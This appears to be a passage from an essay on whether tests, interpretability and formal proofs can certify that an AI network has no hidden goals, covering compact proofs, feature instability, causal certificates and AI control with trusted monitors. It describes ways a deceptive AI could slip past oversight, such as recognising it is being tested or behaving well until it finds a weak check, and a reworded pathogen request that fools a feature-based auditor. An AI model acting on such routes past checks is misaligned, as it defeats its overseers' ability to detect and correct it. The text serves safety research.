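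These theorems rule out a single procedure that answers correctly for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs. For example, it takes one line to prove that a predictor that answers 50% to every question can't favour any outcome through its answers. The theorems also allow a procedure that answers "don't know" in hard cases, and developers could then use only designs that get a clear answer.

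Li and colleagues' proof also assumes unlimited memory and running time, and they note that simulation can check any finite period. A fixed network has neither, because it performs a limited number of steps for each token and its context window holds a limited number of tokens. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and a tester could in principle try them all. An agent that keeps notes in files comes closer to unlimited memory, though the network inside it is still finite.

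The obstacle for a fixed network is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 10⁴⁸² seconds, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

A proof may be possible even when there are too many inputs to test individually. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair, because every even number is a multiple of two. A proof about a large network would have to rely on structure that covers huge numbers of inputs at once, and finding that structure requires understanding how the network works.

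### One mechanism or all of them

Researchers can show that a network plans by finding a single planning mechanism, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for a Sokoban network. They would have had to explain everything that can affect the output, including the 21 channels they couldn't label, to show that the network had no such mechanism.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a network's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception. The mechanism could be in the other 70%. Real teams usually don't even know what percentage they have examined.

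The parts that researchers have explained can mislead them as well. A mechanism may account for all of a network's behaviour on the test examples, while a backup mechanism takes over in other conditions. A feature with a harmless label may contribute to harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues also describe successive explanations of some small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as the rotations of a shape. In 2023, one team explained how these networks worked. In 2024, another argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete.

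Internal tests do much better when researchers know what to look for. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which simple probes predicted almost perfectly when a model would show a behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into it. But we can infer little from success with a known behaviour about how many unknown ones the same probes would miss.

Even a complete account of a network's internals may not reveal which outcome it is working towards. Li and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must update an online service it can reach only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent updates the wrong one, but it observes and records the same things as in a successful run. No monitor that reads only this record can be right in both cases. Similarly, to rule out a goal concerning a particular company, a tester would have to know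 what the network's representations refer to in the world.

### Proofs built on reverse-engineered networks

Some researchers have turned explanations of networks into mathematical proofs about them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights.

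The networks solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The researchers used this explanation to compute less. For example, they proved that a network must be right about a given sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones, each with at most three different numbers, so they only had to check the simpler sequences.

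The table shows the accuracy that different proofs guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks, and roughly how much arithmetic each proof takes:

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
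| Also approximate one minor component | 63.3% | 2 million |
| Do the same, but bound the approximation error more crudely | 0.0003% | 2 million |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's average accuracy. A mistaken explanation can weaken this bound but can't make it false. To ensure this, the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the most harmful way. Small unexplained errors in several components can then add up to make the bound useless, even for a network that works almost perfectly. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to scaling up the method.

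A guarantee of average accuracy is also much weaker than a guarantee for every input. These networks have 16.8 million possible inputs, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on nearly 800,000 of them. If the guarantee were instead that a network avoids a harmful act on 95.3% of inputs, the network could still commit that act on nearly 800,000.

Later work extended these proofs to small networks that had learned group operations. For language models, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to generate a proof automatically from a tool that breaks a network's activations into features. When tested on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds within some individual layers but not for the whole model. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied is more than three times as large as this model.

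Other researchers are trying to prove that their readings of a network are reliable. They often read features from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the real one. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that rewording a sentence can greatly change which features activate. In their main example, a reworded request about growing a pathogen activated features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would have let the request through.

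In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing one word of the input with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 most active features in an average layer unchanged. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since these small changes altered its predicted next word 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to prove which features would survive any rewording within a defined set. In the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, they could guarantee only two or three of the top 20. They had to verify each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle the whole model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove similar guarantees about where a transformer directs its attention when its input changes slightly. Both methods cover only inputs close to a chosen one. That is far more than a single test covers, but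 a tiny part of all possible inputs.

None of these proofs is about goals. Gross and colleagues' method could in principle work for any property that someone can define as a formal score, and MEG is one candidate. But MEG depends on what happens after the network acts, so a proof about MEG would also need an accurate model of the environment.

### What a certificate can cover

Some narrower claims can already be proved. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a network's MEG for an outcome is zero if its output has no causal path to that outcome. A network that forecasts tomorrow's weather can't affect whether it rains, so a tester can certify a score of zero for rain without examining the network. But the same certificate would hold for any network in that position, including one that had rain as a goal.

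This kind of certificate fails once people act on the output. The forecast can affect how many umbrellas people buy, even though it can't affect the weather. Forecasts of share prices, elections or the spread of a disease can also have effects through the people who read them. Developers could prevent this by never showing anyone the answers, but then the network would be useless. Asking only about settled facts doesn't solve the problem either. For example, a company might decide whether to release a finished software patch based on the network's answer about whether it has a flaw.

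A tester can also certify a network by checking every input, if there are few enough. A network that receives only ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs, however many weights it has. In a small grid like CliffWorld, the tester can record what a policy does on every square and calculate its MEG for every goal on her list. The certificate then applies only to that grid and those goals.

Some properties follow from a system's design. A network that keeps no memory between uses can't carry a plan from one use to the next unless its output or something else in its surroundings preserves the plan. A component that can return only a probability can't send an email by itself. These restrictions limit what a goal could achieve, but they don't show that the network has no goals. In Bengio and colleagues' random walk, for example, a predictor could steer the marker using only two different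 probabilities.

### Arguing from how the network was trained

Captains act on tide tables every day, but nobody tests the tables for hidden goals, because we know how people calculate them and nothing in the calculation depends on what happens to the ships. Bengio and colleagues want to justify trust in their Predictor in a similar way, by keeping the consequences of its answers out of its training. They want to make it very unlikely that the Predictor develops goals of its own, whereas earlier researchers proposed ways to contain a superintelligence that might already have them.

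An argument of this kind can cover untested inputs and goals that nobody thought of, and it doesn't become harder to make as the network grows. No behavioural or internal test of a large network has these advantages. The argument also gives developers the definite task of inspecting the training procedure for rewards that depend on consequences.

However, a neural network is much harder to predict from its training procedure than a tide table is from its formulas. LawZero's safety bound depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. The design also requires converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. Their argument covers harm from hidden goals but not harm from misuse or honest mistakes.

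Outsiders also need to know that the developer followed the described procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that formal methods could let a developer prove this, but producing the proof would currently take considerably more computation than the training. Even with that proof, the argument would show only that a hidden goal is unlikely under certain assumptions. Whether this is good enough depends on how well researchers can test those assumptions.

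### Combining imperfect tests

Another approach is to give up on certification and estimate how much each test should lower our estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network has a 10% chance of having a harmful goal, and that a test detects such goals half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the network passes, the chance falls to about 5%. If it passes three such tests whose misses are independent, the chance falls to about 1.4%. But if all three tests miss the same goals, the chance stays at about 5%.

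A varied set of tests is therefore more useful than many similar ones. A network might pass every behavioural test because it recognises that it is being tested, so adding an internal test may help more than adding another thousand prompts. It may also not help, since Barez and colleagues report that AI agents that investigate other models have so far gained no clear benefit from some tools for examining a model's internals.

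Barez and colleagues also recommend that researchers state how much of a network they examined and with which tools. "We found no deception mechanism among the 10% of connections that seemed most influential" is a useful finding, but "the model has no deception mechanism" goes beyond the evidence. Graded evidence like this is enough for many decisions, such as which of two models to deploy. It is much less suited to showing that a catastrophic risk is below one in a million, because that would take many tests with independent errors, and researchers have only a few kinds of test.

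### Not relying on non-agency

Developers can also design safeguards to work whether or not the network has goals. Li and colleagues conclude from their theorem that people should keep checking systems during operation, especially before irreversible actions. They also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step of a task is at least 95% likely to be right when all earlier steps were right, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error can be as low as 0.6%. Checking after every 13 steps keeps the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above one half. If each check corrects 99% of the errors present, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%.

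This calculation assumes that the 95% figure holds whatever has happened so far. That may be reasonable for honest mistakes, but an agent with a hidden goal could behave perfectly until it noticed a weak check. The checks are also imperfect. Li and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

The AI control experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues address deliberate misbehaviour more directly. They improved safety by using a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits to oversee a stronger model that might be working against them. This approach doesn't require proof that the stronger model has no goals, but it moves part of the problem to the overseer. LawZero wants a non-agentic predictor for this role because an overseer with goals of its own might let harmful actions through.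 Using a weaker overseer instead requires evidence that it lacks the capability to cause serious harm. This is also a claim of absence, though a narrower one than claiming it has no goals.
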